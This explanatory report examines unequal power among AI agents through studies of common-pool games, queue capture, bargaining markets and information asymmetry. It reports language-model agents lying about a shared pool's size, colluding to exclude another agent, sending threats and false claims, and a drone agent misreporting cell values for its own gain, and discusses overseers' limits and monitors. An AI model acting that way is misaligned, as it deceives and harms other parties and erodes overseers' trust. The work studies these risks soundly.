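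A strict cap also rules out the orchestrator, because stopping a subordinate reduces that agent's reward to nothing. But no person need be worse off when that happens, so it makes more sense to cap only what principals can lose. Non-domination needs a similar adjustment. On the standard republican account, only a being that acts intentionally on its own beliefs and desires can be dominated, and it isn't clear that a subordinate agent qualifies. The company's people certainly do, so the test is whether they control the orchestrator, which they may need the subordinates' help to do. In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, ethical objections were of little use when other agents ignored the emails raising them. A guaranteed way for subordinates to reach a human would give both them and the human slightly more power.

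In the shopping case, the premium agent will often get to the stock first, but it can't stop the free agent from looking elsewhere. Republican philosophers generally accept markets but draw a limit at basic needs, because people who can't meet those needs may have to submit to whoever will provide for them. A customer who misses every affordable flat, unlike one who misses a concert ticket, may have to take whatever terms a landlord offers, so the guaranteed minimum matters a great deal to that customer.

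The server resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher Andreas Schmidt. In a lawless Wild West, everyone is a superb shot, whoever shoots first kills, and nobody takes revenge. Schmidt holds that these equals dominate one another. MacRae disagrees in *Does domination require unequal power?*, arguing that if equals could dominate each other, domination would no longer involve subordination or inferior status, which seem to be what is wrong with having even a kindly master. This argument concerns people's standing with one another and has little bearing on whether three programs will destroy each other's work, so a safety standard should treat unchecked power as a problem even when everyone has the same amount.

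Equal power can sometimes provide a check, because each side can threaten to retaliate. On the server, an agent can retaliate only if it survives the first attack. Suppose the server's owner adds backups that none of the three agents can alter or delete. The agents are as equal as before, but an attack that would have destroyed a user's work now causes an hour's delay. The backups limit the harm an attack can do, and a measure of equality would not detect that improvement.

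The most useful combination for safety is to cap what principals can lose and to scrutinize the agents that hold the most power more closely. Fairness among principals is a separate matter, and the guaranteed minimum addresses it more directly than equality among agents does.

### The safety argument for spreading power

There is also a case for spreading power that doesn't depend on fairness. The career-advice organisation behind 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends sharing powerful AI capabilities among many parties as a safeguard against a few people seizing control. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that futures with several very powerful AI systems tend to be safer than futures with one. The general argument has four premises:

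1. Any agent may fail or turn hostile.
2. The harm grows with the power of the agent that fails.
3. Spreading power reduces the most that any one agent holds, and so the worst harm that one failure can do.
4. The cost of spreading it is acceptable.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't cover harm that occurs when no agent fails. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which agents took turns led to dramatically different outcomes, even when all of them were told to follow the same standards. Dividing one agent's job among ten creates more interactions of this kind.

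Whether the second premise is true depends on how we measure power. If power means the ability to harm others, the premise is true almost by definition. But if it means votes, money or computing, an agent with little of it can still do enormous damage in the wrong place. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, give the example of an electricity grid run by decentralised AI, where a mistake could cause a widespread blackout.

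Some invented numbers illustrate the third premise. Suppose one agent controls everything and has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If its power is instead divided equally among ten agents, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails rises to nearly 10%. But if harm is proportional to power, each failure does a tenth of the harm, so the expected harm is the same.

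Dividing power among agents helps when large failures are disproportionately bad. Suppose an irreversible disaster requires six tenths of the total power. If one agent holds all the power, the chance of disaster in a given year is 1 in 100. If ten agents hold equal shares and each fails independently at that same rate, at least six would have to fail in the same year, and the chance of that is about 1 in 5 billion.

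Correlated failures remove most of this benefit. If half of each agent's 1% risk comes from a flaw in the model they all run on, and the flaw makes all ten fail together, the chance of disaster is about 1 in 200. Spreading power then makes disaster half as likely, whereas it would make disaster fifty million times less likely if the agents failed independently. Agents' behaviour can also be correlated without any fault. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* identifies overload from correlated behaviour as the main safety risk when agents share limited capacity, since agents that reason alike may all draw on it at once.

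The calculation also assumes that the agents divide power among themselves, but each of the three administrators has full power over the server. If any one of them can destroy everything on it, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the risk is about 3%, compared with 1% for a single administrator. Anyone who proposes to spread power therefore needs to say whether the agents would have to act together to do serious damage.

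One objection to the fourth premise is that hierarchy is efficient. Twelve agents that all coordinate with one another need 66 links, while an orchestrator with eleven subordinates needs only 11. For society as a whole, Sharp and colleagues warn that caps on agents' power could hold back innovation, and that forced sharing of computing power could divert it from large projects that benefit the public. But inequality can have drawbacks too, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) found that cooperation among language-model agents did not carry over from equal to unequal power. The balance will differ between systems, and a single orchestrator may be well worth the risk for a team that writes advertising copy.

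A strictly equal distribution of power would rule out oversight, because an overseer has to be able to stop the agents it watches and so needs power over them that they don't have over it. One solution is to keep this extra power narrow, for instance by letting the overseer halt actions but not take them, and to make the overseer answer to someone else. This is compatible with a standard that caps power or one that requires accountability, though halting an action can itself do harm, as it would in a hospital.

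Accountability gets harder when overseers are much less capable than the systems they oversee. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), unelected institutions avoid dominating people, to the extent they do, because the people they serve can still monitor, contest and override their decisions. If an AI system's power comes from a vast advantage in ability, reforming the institution around it may not restore that control. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that a wider capability gap does the most damage to checks that require overseers to follow the system's reasoning, and less to outside intervention. Limiting the system's permissions or cutting off its computing power could therefore still work when its explanations are too difficult for anyone to assess.

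## When one agent controls a shared resource

Whether a hierarchy is worth its risks depends on how the agent at the top behaves, and on what the others do because they expect it to behave badly. Experimenters have studied both in games about a common-pool resource, a shared stock such as a fishing ground that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys.

The AI experiments copy a game for people. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, put 280 students into 70 anonymous groups of four, and each group played once. In the common-pool version, a group started with $120 in a shared fund. Each player could take up to $30 but earned only $1 for every $3 taken. The four players then split the rest equally. A group earned $120 in total if nobody took anything and $40 if everyone took the maximum.

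In some groups, all four players chose at the same time. In others, three chose first and the fourth chose after seeing what they had taken. The fourth player was called a boss if the usual $30 limit applied, and a king if the only limit was what remained in the fund.

A boss made no detectable difference to what the group earned from the common pool (p = 0.71, against the usual threshold of 0.05), but a king made a large difference. Players who went before a king left an average of $13.41 of the $30 each could have taken, significantly less than players in groups of equals did. The kings then took about $48 of the roughly $70 they found. On these averages, a group with a king earned about $55, not far above the $40 minimum.

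Kings took much less when the money started out as private property. In that version, each player had $10 and could pay into a fund that tripled contributions, with possible payoffs equivalent to those in the common-pool version. The players who went first were about as generous in both versions, but kings took an average of only $0.63 from the fund. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity, since players who pay in their own money have done the king a favour, while drawing on a common pool only makes it smaller.

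These kings played only one round, so they had no later rounds to consider. But *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) found that unequal power reduced efficiency even when people played repeatedly, especially in games where they took from a shared stock.

### The game with language models

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* adapts the common-pool game to AI in a simulation called SovSim. Four agents, all running on the same language model, play for up to 12 rounds. The pool starts at $120. Whatever remains at the end of a round doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 remains the pool collapses and the game is over. An agent that takes *z* in a round earns

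*z*/3 + (what remains after everyone has taken)/4

The experiment has four conditions. In the first, four equal "citizens" choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30. In the second, three "workers" choose first and a boss with the same limit chooses last. In the third, a king chooses after three "peasants" and can take everything they leave. In the fourth, the king can also tell the peasants the size of the pool, which they can't see, and he may lie about it.

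Suppose all four agents take $15 from a full pool. That leaves $60, which doubles back to $120, and each agent earns 5 + 15 = 20. The table shows what happens if one agent takes more while the other three still take $15.

| | The one who takes more earns | Each other agent earns | Pool in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes 15 | – | 20 | 120 |
| A citizen or boss takes 30 | 21.25 | 16.25 | 90 |
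| A king takes the remaining 75 | 25 | 5 | 0 |

Each extra dollar taken earns the taker about 8 cents and costs every other agent 25 cents. A citizen or a boss can lower another agent's payoff by 3.75 in this round, and a king can lower it by 15. The gap grows much wider over later rounds. If a citizen takes $30 in the first round and every agent then takes only $9 in the second and $12 in the third, the pool is full again after the third round, and each of the other agents has lost a total of 8.25. If a king empties the pool in the first round, each of them loses 235, which is 15 in that round plus 20 for each of the eleven rounds wiped out.

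Adversarial power, the loss one agent can inflict on another in a single step, therefore reflects the king's larger set of actions. But it gives a boss the same score as a citizen, so it does not reflect the advantage of moving last. Workers who expect the boss to take $30 can keep the pool full only by taking $9 each (amounts must be multiples of 3). The boss then earns 25.75 a round and each worker 18.75.

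OpenAI's GPT-5 played almost exactly this way. Its workers took less so the boss could take more for eleven rounds, and in the twelfth everyone took the maximum because there were no later rounds to save the pool for. That pattern gives the boss about $293 over the game and each worker about $216. The pool survived every time, so measuring only survival would not distinguish this group from a group of equals.

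### What eleven models did

Each model played every condition five times. The table counts the runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
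| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The survival rate was lower than among equals by an average of 34.5 per cent under a boss, 72.7 per cent under a king and 87.3 per cent under a king who could lie. The boss average combines six models that did no worse than among equals, much like the human players, with five that lost most or all of their successful runs.

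In a more detailed analysis of six of the models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. Among 30 pairs of runs matched by model and random seed, the pool lasted longer under the boss in 22 pairs and longer under the king in one. A $30 limit on one agent therefore made the pool last much longer, without any change to the model or its goals.

The kings' false reports had less effect than the last column suggests, mostly moving money to the king from a pool that was going to collapse anyway. Kings in these six models misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it so that the peasants would take less. The pool collapsed after 3.8 rounds instead of 4.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The king's average share of what the peasants left rose from 56 to 65 per cent, and payoffs became less equal.

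### Greedy kings and frightened peasants

Across the eleven models, the pool tended to last less time when the leader took a larger share of what remained (a correlation of −0.86). *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource.

This is plainly right for some models. The kings played by Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B took everything in the first round. In one run, GPT-4o-mini's king found $78 in the pool, compared its payoffs for that round only, and took $72. It judged that this left a reasonable amount to regenerate, but the remaining $6 was half of what the pool needed to survive.

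GPT-5 doesn't fit the explanation as well. Its pool always survived under a boss and never under a king, yet the two took almost the same average share of the remainder, 37.3 per cent for the boss and 37.5 for the king. In the first round the king took less, an average of $25.80 compared with the boss's $30. The peasants, however, took $15.60 each in that round, while the workers took about $9. If the peasants had also taken $9 each, the king's $25.80 would have left enough for the pool to refill completely.

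The peasants didn't hold back because, according to their written reasoning, they expected the king to take whatever they left and wanted to secure their own share first. Peasants running on o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason at length, made the same argument more rigorously. One o4-mini peasant reasoned backwards from the last round and concluded that everyone would take the maximum in every round.

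A king can therefore ruin a commons without being especially greedy, because the others react to what it could do. The GPT-5 peasants also misjudged their king, at least at the start, even though it ran on the same model as they did. A cap on the leader protects the pool by limiting the damage a greedy leader can do and by letting the others know how much room they need to leave.

The two quantities are also not independent, so the correlation calls for some caution. A pool usually collapses in a round when somebody takes most of what is left, and in a game that lasts one or two rounds, that round makes up most of the leader's average. So some of the correlation would appear no matter who started the decline.

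Llama-3.3-70B failed in yet another way. Its peasants took $15 each in the first round, which would have been sustainable if the king had done the same. The king took $60, and the pool recovered to only $30. The peasants then cut back to $9 each, but their combined $27 still exceeded the $15 that all four agents together could take without shrinking the pool further.

### Knowing the rules was not enough

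The models seem to have understood the game despite these failures. In separate tests of 50 questions each, six models calculated the next pool almost perfectly and chose a sustainable long-term strategy over an immediate grab 92 to 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini picked the sustainable amount in every question of another test, yet its pool lasted a single round under a king. In games where the king could lie, o4-mini's pool lasted 1.2 rounds on average, even though the model spotted every false announcement in the test.

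A model playing the king can work out the sustainable amount when asked, but doesn't act on that knowledge when nobody asks. For a peasant, the knowledge may be useless, since a peasant can't stop the king from taking more. Better reasoning can even make things worse if it leads the peasants to expect betrayal. A developer who tested only whether a model understood sustainability would have passed models that destroyed the pool almost at once.

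GPT-4o did best overall. In one run its king took nothing in the first round and explained that it wanted to encourage restraint. Its kings generally took modest amounts until the last round, when they took about $75 and openly reasoned that there was no future left to preserve. Their restraint benefited everyone for eleven rounds, but it depended on there being more rounds to come.

As king, GPT-4o took far less than people did in its first round but considerably more in its last, which is the fairer comparison because the people also had no later rounds to consider. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* compares the $17.40 that GPT-4o's kings took in the first round with a human figure of $18.16, and calls the model the closest to human behaviour. But $18.16 is only what the human kings took beyond the ordinary $30 limit, so they took about $48 in all.

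Gemini-3.1-Flash reversed the usual roles. Its peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, while its king did so in only one of the twelve rounds. The pool survived because the king kept making up for the peasants' overuse. With a less restrained king, the same peasants' harvesting would have exhausted the pool, so the five successful runs are weak evidence that the arrangement is safe.

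### How much the simulation can show

Almost all the groups of equals in SovSim succeeded, which is surprising because groups did much worse in an earlier simulation. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, in which five equal agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. The agents choose privately, see what everyone took, and then discuss it. GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models, but it kept the resource going for the full 12 months in only 53.3 per cent of runs. In SovSim, its groups of equals succeeded in 100 per cent of runs without any discussion.

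The payoffs probably explain much of this. A GovSim agent earns only what it takes. A SovSim agent also earns a quarter of whatever is left each round, so it gains very little by taking more. Each SovSim agent would earn 30 a round if nobody took anything, compared with 20 if everyone took the sustainable $15. The problem is therefore unusually easy for equals in SovSim, and the percentage falls might be smaller where equals already struggle.

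GovSim also shows that one selfish member with no special power can harm a group. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch, the others objected, and it cut back. Discussion in general reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

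SovSim's peasants could neither talk to the king nor punish it, and human communities that manage a commons successfully rely heavily on both communication and punishment. The experiment therefore shows the effects of unequal power when the weaker agents can't restrain the stronger one. It didn't test whether a few messages would have reassured the GPT-5 peasants, who seem to have needed little more than a believable promise.

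Each condition also had only five runs, and often fewer distinct ones, because the experimenter set the models to pick their most likely output every time and several then played the same game five times. Gemini-3.1-Flash's results under a king, for example, were identical in every run. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were also tested with more randomness. The gap between equals and a king persisted, although GPT-4o now lost one run in five at the higher randomness settings. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no real difference to either model, so they weren't just acting out a story about kings.

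Every group consisted of copies of one model, whereas agents from several developers would use a real shared resource. All eleven models have since been replaced by newer versions. The individual scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the differences between them are informative. Under identical rules, some kings emptied the pool at once and others protected it for eleven rounds, so anyone who gives an agent this much control needs to test that agent in that role.

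### Capturing a queue without special powers

A king's control comes from the rules, but agents can also gain control of a resource when the rules treat them all alike. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, call this priority monopolisation. (Equal agents can also overload a shared queue without any of them capturing it, which is a different problem.)

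In the experiment, agents A, B and C queue in that order for one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models. Each agent's job has a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 each and the next 24 cost $150 each, and each stage must fit within one price period. Every agent starts with $180, exactly enough for the long stage at the cheap price, and receives $500 after completing that stage. The short stage costs $120 in the cheap period and $600 in the expensive one. An agent that can't run both stages in the cheap period therefore can't afford to finish.

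After completing a stage, an agent normally goes to the back of the queue. It can also use an action called GUARANTEE, which moves one other agent to the front. The action was free in one version of the experiment and cost $80 in the other. The agents' instructions were to maximise their own profit, and the design did not require them to form an alliance.

In four of six trials, A used the action after its first stage, each time to move C up. Moving B up would have changed nothing, because B was already next. A sometimes described the move as creating an ally and sometimes as a way to unsettle its competitors without giving anything up. C usually returned the favour, calling it a way to "solidify a powerful alliance".

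When the action was free, the processor tended to run A, C, A, then C. Those four stages take 6, 6, 4 and 4 hours, which fills the whole cheap period. A and C finished their jobs, but B never started.

Excluding B took both A and C. If A had moved C up and C had done nothing in return, B would have run next and completed its long stage by hour 18. But once A had helped C, C could exclude B with one decision, moving A ahead again, which left only four cheap hours, two fewer than B needed. Like R's power in the earlier voting example, C's power over B came from what another agent had just done.

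Huang and colleagues report fewer monopolisation failures when the action cost $80. The alliance then lasted for one exchange. A finished its job, but C completed only its long stage. At the experiment's prices, however, B was no better off. Sixteen cheap hours had gone, B's six-hour stage no longer fitted into the remaining four, and running it in the expensive period would have cost $900. This outcome doesn't count as a failure, even though B gets nothing and four cheap hours go to waste, because the definition requires the successful agents to use up the entire cheap period.

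The alliance may not have made the group as a whole worse off. The three jobs need 30 hours and only 20 are cheap, so at most two can finish. The alliance finished two and left one agent with nothing. If everyone had kept to the original queue, which looks fair, all three agents would have completed their long stage by hour 18, but none could have fitted a short stage into the two cheap hours left. If half-finished work is worth something to each owner, the queue is better for B's owner and perhaps for the group. But if only complete jobs have value, the queue gives B its turn and leaves every owner without a usable result.

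## When a stronger or better-informed agent bargains with a weaker one

An agent in a market needs the other side's agreement to make a deal, unlike the kings in the common-pool game, who could take whatever the others left. The other side can refuse if it would do better without a deal, which limits what a strong agent can take from a weak one but still leaves room for very unequal terms.

### Where bargaining power comes from

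Suppose agents A and B can earn 100 together if they agree on how to divide it. If the talks fail, each gets its fallback, meaning whatever it could obtain without the other. The mathematician John Nash argued in 1950 that two equally skilled bargainers will settle on the split that maximises

(A's share − A's fallback) × (B's share − B's fallback)

When the shares have to add up to 100, each side gets its fallback and they divide the rest equally. If both fallbacks are 0, each side gets 50. Suppose instead that A has another offer worth 40 and B's fallback is still 0. That leaves 60 to divide, so A gets 40 + 30 = 70 and B gets 30.

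A credible threat has the same effect. Suppose neither side has another offer, but A can inflict a loss of 40 on B if the talks fail. B's fallback is then −40, and an agreement is worth 140 more to the two sides together than failure. Each side gains half of that, so A gets 70 and B gets −40 + 70 = 30, the same split as if A had found another buyer. A can therefore profit from its adversarial power over B without using it.

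Patience matters because delay costs money. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal to a fraction δ of what it was. Each side accepts an offer that is worth at least as much as refusing and making its own offer one round later. Working this through gives the side that makes the first offer a share of

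(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ is its own patience and δ₂ is the other side's. If both are 0.9, the first side gets about 53%. If the second side's patience drops to 0.4, the first side gets about 94%, because the second side can't afford to wait for a better offer.

Skill can also tilt the split. Economists often allow for this by giving A a fraction α of the gains instead of half:

A's share = A's fallback + α × (100 − both fallbacks)

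Bargaining power in the narrow sense is this α, the share of the gains a party can secure. It excludes the effect of fallbacks, which is why A's α was one half both when A got 50 and when it got 70.

An agent can also gain bargaining power from private information. If it knows the worst price the other side would accept, it can aim for that price. Otherwise it has to guess, and may ask for too little, or ask for too much and lose the deal.

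### A market with two grades of agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let language models trade people's real belongings. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees each received a budget of $100. The company's model, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting the employees. They struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, in the market whose deals the employees carried out.

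Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know this.

In the mixed runs, people completed 2.07 more deals on average when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Anthropic also compared prices for the same item across runs and found that Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each gap is about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

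The price gaps may slightly overstate the effect of haggling skill. Participants got their models at random, but their agents weren't randomly paired to trade, and Opus may have been better at finding good trading partners. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This gap is more than twice the $2.45 gap for identical items, but much of it probably comes from differences in the goods sold.

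The owners hardly noticed any of this, even though they saw their results from all four runs. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a fair deal, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, but the group was also too small to rule out a real preference. People who can't see a disadvantage are unlikely to pay to remove it. This strengthens the case for remedies that work even if people don't notice the disadvantage, such as the baseline services and agent credentials that *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions.

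Telling a weaker agent to be tough didn't appear to make up for its disadvantage. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Selling agents with these instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices their owners had set. Since the owners chose their own instructions, this is weaker evidence than the comparison of models.

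### List prices protect buyers more than sellers

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) had nine models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. These models are old now, but the gaps between them are still informative.

When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. Of three weaker models buying from the same seller, two paid about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 had and the third paid 1.1% more. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from the weaker models, prices fell by 7% to 14%.

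A weak buyer had less to lose here because the retail price was public. A buyer that didn't haggle would normally have paid the list price, which was not much more than DeepSeek-R1 paid. Nothing similar protected a weak seller. The second-hand goods in Project Deal had no list price, which may be why weak buyers and weak sellers lost about the same amount there.

The losses are larger than the percentages suggest. The sample included property, which raised the average price to about $1.4 million, so a buyer who overpaid by 2% at that price lost nearly $30,000. Zhu and colleagues describe the drop for sellers as lower earnings, but their figures measure changes in the sale price. Because the wholesale cost stays the same, profit falls by a larger percentage. If an item costs $80 and normally sells for $100, a 10% lower price cuts the profit in half.

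### Holding out for more

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models on a more complicated deal. A manufacturer and a retailer have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60 in the shop. Only the retailer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

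Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit in these pairings and when each model faced a copy of itself.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2, the stronger model, did better than GPT-5-mini as buyer or seller, whichever model it faced. It did so by taking a larger share of the profit, since the total hardly changed. Unequal pairs realised 96.8% of the possible joint profit and equal pairs 96.1%. These percentages leave out the cost of delay, so they would be lower in a business where waiting is expensive. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out for an average of 2.46 rounds, compared with GPT-5-mini's 2.03, and earned $931 per deal, compared with $680.

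Liang and Xu also controlled patience directly by giving each agent a value of δ and telling both agents both values. In the pairings of GPT models, buyers got about 67% of the profit when their own δ was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and about 26% when the values were swapped. This gap of roughly 40 points is much larger than the 17-point gap between the two unequal pairings in the table. Theory predicts buyer's shares of about 91% and 13% for these values, so the patient agents took far less than they could have. When models face copies of themselves, the study's design explains only about 15% of all the variation in shares, and patience accounts for 90% of that explained portion.

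An owner can exploit this by making an agent act more patient than the owner really is. When a seller's true δ was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned their owner more if they were told it was 0.9. Tough instructions achieved little in Project Deal, but they mainly change an agent's manner, while a higher δ changes what it is trying to maximise. The experimenters also presented the value to the other agent as a fact, which a real opponent would have good reason to doubt.

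General ability doesn't always decide who gets more. In deals between the best models of three companies, Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7% of the profit as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller. Gemini tended to open by claiming 82% to 92% of the gains, while Qwen mostly responded to offers by asking for its costs plus a margin. Liang and Xu conclude that a provider's bargaining style can override capability. All three were top models, though, so the result shows that style can decide between near equals, but not whether it could make up for a large gap in ability.

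The weakest models sometimes accepted contracts that left their owners worse off than having no deal, whereas even a small share of the gains would have left them better off. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts that would lose money, yet in 19.2% of negotiations between copies of the weakest models, one side accepted a loss. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the best ones. Most of the losses fell on buyers that had overestimated what they could earn from the goods, even though their opponents were no stronger than they were. Similarly, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models that Zhu and colleagues tested, went over its budget in nearly 12% of cases.

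### Better terms without deception

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) tested whether strong agents send weak agents more lies and threats, and did not find that they do. We would expect this pattern if strong agents got their better terms by misleading weak ones. In the simulation, agents (usually four) each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a year. Each agent starts with $500, competes for the same customers and is scored on its own profit. The agents can trade stock and send one another private emails.

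The researchers had a language model classify 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years, and checked factual claims against the simulation's records. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to fix prices or a false factual claim, and 12.6% did. They ranked twelve models by how much profit each made when running the business alone. A larger gap in rank between sender and recipient did not make a misaligned email noticeably more likely (odds ratio 1.04, where 1 means no effect; p = 0.91). Stronger models didn't send more of these emails overall either (the correlation between rank and misalignment was −0.07).

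The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the sender had recently received a misaligned email from the recipient, and 1.58 times as high if the sender was short of stock. Both factors predicted misaligned emails better than the difference in ability between the agents did.

This is decent evidence against a strong tendency to target weaker agents, but it can't rule out a moderate one. When two other models classified the same emails, the plausible odds ratios ranged from 0.40 to 1.60 and from 0.58 to 2.52. About 65% of the misaligned emails were false factual claims, and many of these may have been mistakes. The main classifier did not confirm an intention to deceive in any of the 131 false claims for which it had a summary of the agent's reasoning. If an agent is wrong about whether it has made a payment, there's no reason to expect its errors to affect mostly weaker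 partners.

The result is compatible with the unequal prices in the other studies because an agent can take a larger share without deceiving anyone. In Project Deal, a Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. An Opus agent asked $60 for the same ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. Neither asking price was a lie, and asking for more, waiting longer and finding more buyers are ordinary parts of trade. An agent that does them well will get better terms from both weaker and stronger partners.

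A monitor that reads emails for lies and threats could therefore approve every message in a market where the owners of weak agents consistently pay more. To find the problem, someone would have to compare prices across many similar deals. Anthropic could do this because it ran the same market four times, which nobody can do with a real market.

Honest dealing among vending-machine operators is also weak evidence of how firms will treat consumers. The vending agents ran similar small businesses, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. A firm could tell its agent to pressure customers, and Sharp and colleagues warn that corporate agents could use false scarcity and hidden information on them at a speed and scale that no human sales staff could match.

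### Knowing the other side's limit

To isolate the effect of information, Huang and colleagues had a supplier and a purchaser negotiate a single price over up to ten rounds. In one set of trials, the supplier's cost was 40 and the purchaser's limit was 120. In the other, the figures were 70 and 150, so there was 80 to divide in both. Each agent knew its own figure and not the other's. The experimenters then gave the supplier progressively more information:

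1. nothing beyond its own cost
2. a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry
3. confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier
4. all of this, plus the purchaser's exact limit

The supplier did best when it knew the purchaser's limit. Its highest shares of the gains were 56% in the first set and 68% in the second, or prices of about 85 and 124, compared with 80 and 110 for an equal split. The supplier typically opened just below the limit and planned to concede very little, but it ended up much closer to the middle than it intended.

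Less information didn't always lead to a smaller advantage. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first set and raised it in the second. In the second set, confirming that the purchaser was desperate caused almost all the negotiations to fail, which left both sides with nothing.

Failure of this kind doesn't require a mistake. Suppose the supplier's cost is 70 and it thinks the purchaser's limit is equally likely to be 150 or 250. If it makes a single final offer of 145, the purchaser always accepts and the supplier earns 75. If it demands 240, it earns 170 half the time, or 85 on average. Demanding 240 is the better bet, but the deal fails whenever the limit is really 150. Knowing the exact limit would prevent this. A supplier that knows only that the purchaser is desperate has a reason to demand a lot and no way of telling how much is too much. (These numbers are invented,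 but the suppliers in the third condition did open very high and concede little.)

Each condition had only three runs, so the exact shares could easily change in a larger experiment. The purchaser's lack of alternatives may also have affected its own behaviour, since an agent with a poor fallback has reason to give way whether or not the supplier knows about it. The share of the gains is defined only for completed deals, so comparing shares alone would miss the condition in which the purchaser rarely got a deal and therefore did worst.

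An agent can also reveal its own limit. Zhu and colleagues told their buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them readily when the seller asked early in the conversation. Some sellers then based their offers on the budget, even when it was above the retail price, and the buyers accepted without objecting. This happened mostly to buyers with generous budgets, so a larger budget became a disadvantage.

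One defence is to give a buying agent a lower spending limit than the owner's real one. In the same study, buyers with tight budgets got discounts up to nearly nine percentage points larger. However, part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer that can't pay more than the wholesale price can only agree to deals with a large discount. A limit that is too low also rules out deals the owner would have been glad to make.

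### Misreporting what only one agent can see

Knowing more is especially valuable when other agents depend on you for information. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had two simulated drones explore a grid whose cells were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator chose four cells and sent their true values to the first drone, which passed the information on to the second. The second drone had no map and no contact with the coordinator. It chose a cell first, and the first drone then chose from the rest. Both drones had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

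In eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of the first drone's 128 reports were false, with rates in individual runs between 37.5% and 75%. Most often the drone reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2, which made the second-best cell look like the best.

In the first round of one run, the best cell was worth 2 points and the next best was worth 1. The first drone reported their values as 0 and 2, so the second drone took the cell worth 1 and the first drone took the one worth 2. The first drone misreported the values in the same way in all four rounds and finished with 8 points to the second drone's 4. If it had reported honestly, the second drone could have taken the best cell each time and finished with 8 points to the first drone's 4. The team's total would have been 12 either way.

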